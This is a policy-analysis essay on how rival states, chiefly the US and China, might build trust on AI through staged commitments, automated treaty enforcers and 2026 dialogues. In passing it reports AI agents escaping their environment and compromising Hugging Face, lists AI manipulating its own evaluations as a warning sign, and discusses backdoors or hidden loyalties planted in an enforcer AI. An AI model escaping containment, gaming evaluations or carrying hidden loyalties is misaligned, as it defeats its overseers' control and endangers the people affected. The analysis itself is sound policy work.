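In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling observed that parties who cannot trust each other with one large bargain may manage a series of small ones. Cheating on any single step gains little and puts all the later steps at risk.

In *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), the economist Joel Watson modeled a partnership in which each side may be either trustworthy or an opportunist who would rather betray the other than cooperate indefinitely. He showed that two trustworthy partners can establish cooperation, however suspicious they are at first, if the stakes start low enough and rise at a suitable pace.

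The pace matters because an opportunist might behave well until there is more to steal. Take the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a government with a discount factor of 0.3, which is too impatient to keep the full agreement. Compared with having no agreement, complying at full scale brings it 2 points a round and cheating brings 4 points once. If the stakes grow by a factor g at each stage, it cheats now instead of waiting one more stage as long as

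4 ≥ 2 + 0.3 × 4g,

which means that g can be at most 1.67. If the stakes start at 1 per cent of full scale and grow by two-thirds each time, they reach 99 per cent after nine increases. An opportunist with this discount factor cheats at the very first stage, and the victim loses a hundredth of what the same betrayal would have taken from it under the full agreement. If the stakes doubled each time, the opportunist would comply at first and cheat later.

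A state that wants permanent dominance is harder to expose. It may be very patient, and it gains nothing it cares about by cheating on a minor early step, so it could comply perfectly for years until a bid for dominance had a real chance. Its partner would learn little from those years except that it wasn't greedy for small gains.

The rivals would therefore also have to divide the dangerous step itself. Suppose one large step gives a cheat a 20 per cent chance of dominance, while each of ten smaller steps gives it a 2 per cent chance, which is slightly too low to make cheating worthwhile if dominance is worth 100. Dividing the step then deters cheating if the other side discovers each attempt before the next step. If the cheat can try at every step unnoticed, its overall chance is 18 per cent, which is hardly better for the other side than the 20 per cent from a single large step.

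If each step is reversible, a betrayed state loses less because it can restart its own programme, but the cheat can restart too. Mothballing chips instead of destroying them, for example, is safer for the side that complies but shortens breakout time. Whether reversibility helps on balance depends on how fast each side could get its equipment running again and whether the side that moved first could stop the other.

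States have taken reciprocal steps without verification before. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet measures eight days later. Each side could take the other's word partly because both kept thousands of long-range weapons, so hiding some short-range ones would not have brought either side dominance.

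Rivals might also agree in advance on when to slow down. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a list of warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, attempts by AI systems to manipulate their own evaluations, or unusual increases in computing power. When these signs appeared, the parties would slow or pause specified kinds of development before a system reached the dangerous capability. This would be less demanding for each government than a permanent speed limit. But a leading state close to a warning sign would have the best information about it and the strongest reason to keep quiet.

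### Building an enforcer together

An enforcer that acts automatically could remove the need for the victim of a breach to punish the cheat later.

*Program Equilibrium* (2004), by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, shows that cooperation can be an equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma even when there are no future rounds. Each of the two players submits a program that can read the other's text before choosing. One such program cooperates if the other is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. When both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different one.

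States might have an AI system carry out a treaty. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could preserve a detailed set of goals for a very long time by keeping many copies and correcting any that drifted. An institution run by such systems could apply a treaty long after the people who signed it had died.

An enforcer of the agreement could have narrow or broad powers. One with narrow powers might control only the AI chips, which would shut down unless they regularly received a new licence. It could respond to a breach in seconds, whereas Iklé and Roberts expected governments to argue for months, but it could respond just as quickly to a false alarm. It could not control chips that a state had hidden. An enforcer with broad powers would have enough force to stop either state, so it would hold a decisive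 strategic advantage itself.

For the commitment to be credible, each side would have to examine how the system was built and trained, and confirm that the version in operation was the one it had examined. The enforcer would need to act without asking either government at the time, and to do what the treaty meant even in situations nobody had foreseen.

Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that last condition. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in 2026 that no lab had solved alignment well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. Alignment is the problem of making AI reliably pursue its intended goals. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Both remarks appear in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

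The rules for changing the enforcer present another difficulty, because any system that people can correct is one that people can also corrupt.

| Who must approve a change | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Either government | A cheat can switch off enforcement |
| Both governments | One can block the repair of a fault that helps it |
| Any two of three, including a neutral country | A cheat needs only one accomplice |

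Without anyone's approval, an engineer might train a hidden loyalty into the system, a chip manufacturer might leave a backdoor in its hardware, or the country housing its computers could seize them. The side with the more advanced AI would have an advantage in both planting and finding hidden loyalties and backdoors. The two governments could also agree to rewrite the treaty at everyone else's expense.

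Until the enforcer was working, the rivals would still need to restrain themselves. If each expected to lose its chance of dominance when the enforcer took over, the last months before then would be the most dangerous.

### Companies that would slow down if others did

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for "pacing the frontier". Wagman summarises the proposal as covering action first inside AI companies, then among companies and governments, and finally worldwide, including China. It would place independent evaluators inside the companies, but Wagman notes that this would not let Beijing know whether an American lab was continuing in secret.

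Other people in the industry made similar appeals that month. Pachocki called racing forward at all costs absurd given the stakes. Axios found that company leaders and researchers increasingly believed they could not safely slow the race on their own, and wanted governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. OpenAI did pause parts of its development after its AI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

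One would expect companies in a trust dilemma to offer conditional support for a slowdown, but a company that intends to keep racing can easily offer it too, because the condition may never be met. Actions that put a company at a disadvantage are better evidence of its intentions. OpenAI's pause is one example, although it followed an accident and was only partial. As evidence in the other direction, the New York legislator Alex Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits.

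The American government rejected the idea of pausing. "We can't pause," Bessent said, because the Chinese wouldn't, and if China pulled ahead on AI "then nothing else matters". His argument combines the fear of being the only side to hold back with the belief that almost everything depends on who leads in AI.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi held their first meeting of 2026 in Beijing in May. They discussed AI only lightly, and neither government's account explicitly mentioned competition over technology, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

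The US and Chinese governments went further in September, when officials held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States. China's commerce ministry confirmed the dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). During Xi's state visit a few days later, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue, with another round due by November, and to open a channel for discussing AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports the same terms as the White House.

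The Trump administration calls these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but it uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name doesn't mean that the two sides are negotiating limits on AI that surpasses people. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that dialogue must not drift towards global governance. It was unclear which incidents would qualify, or what each side would have to tell the other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

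In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) compares the two governments' records of the September meeting. The Chinese record adds that AI must stay under human control, and the American one sets out the dialogue and the channel. Lonergan notes that these measures include no verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI development. She classes them as confidence-building measures (voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misunderstandings) rather than arms control.

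A channel for reporting incidents could still be useful to rivals who fear sabotage. A government whose AI system had caused damage abroad could use it to explain that the damage was an accident before the other side retaliated. The channel would do much less to expose a secret project, since a government that was breaking the agreement would not report its own violation.

The leaders met again on 19 November at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The two countries made a similar commitment in 2024, when they agreed on the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

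China's official account is less specific and does not mention military decisions. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urges both countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, and Trump names super intelligence as an area for cooperation. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails", a phrase that does not appear in Xinhua's account. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump also used the summit to speak against global rules that could constrain AI.

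Neither Bessent's description nor Xinhua's account includes any arrangement for verification. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. Checking it would be difficult anyway, because satellites and chip registers cannot reveal whether a military headquarters follows a procedure for human approval.

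The two leaders may keep a promise to leave humans in charge of military decisions even without verification, since neither is likely to want machines starting wars without permission. But a state could keep that promise and still build an AI that gave it permanent dominance.
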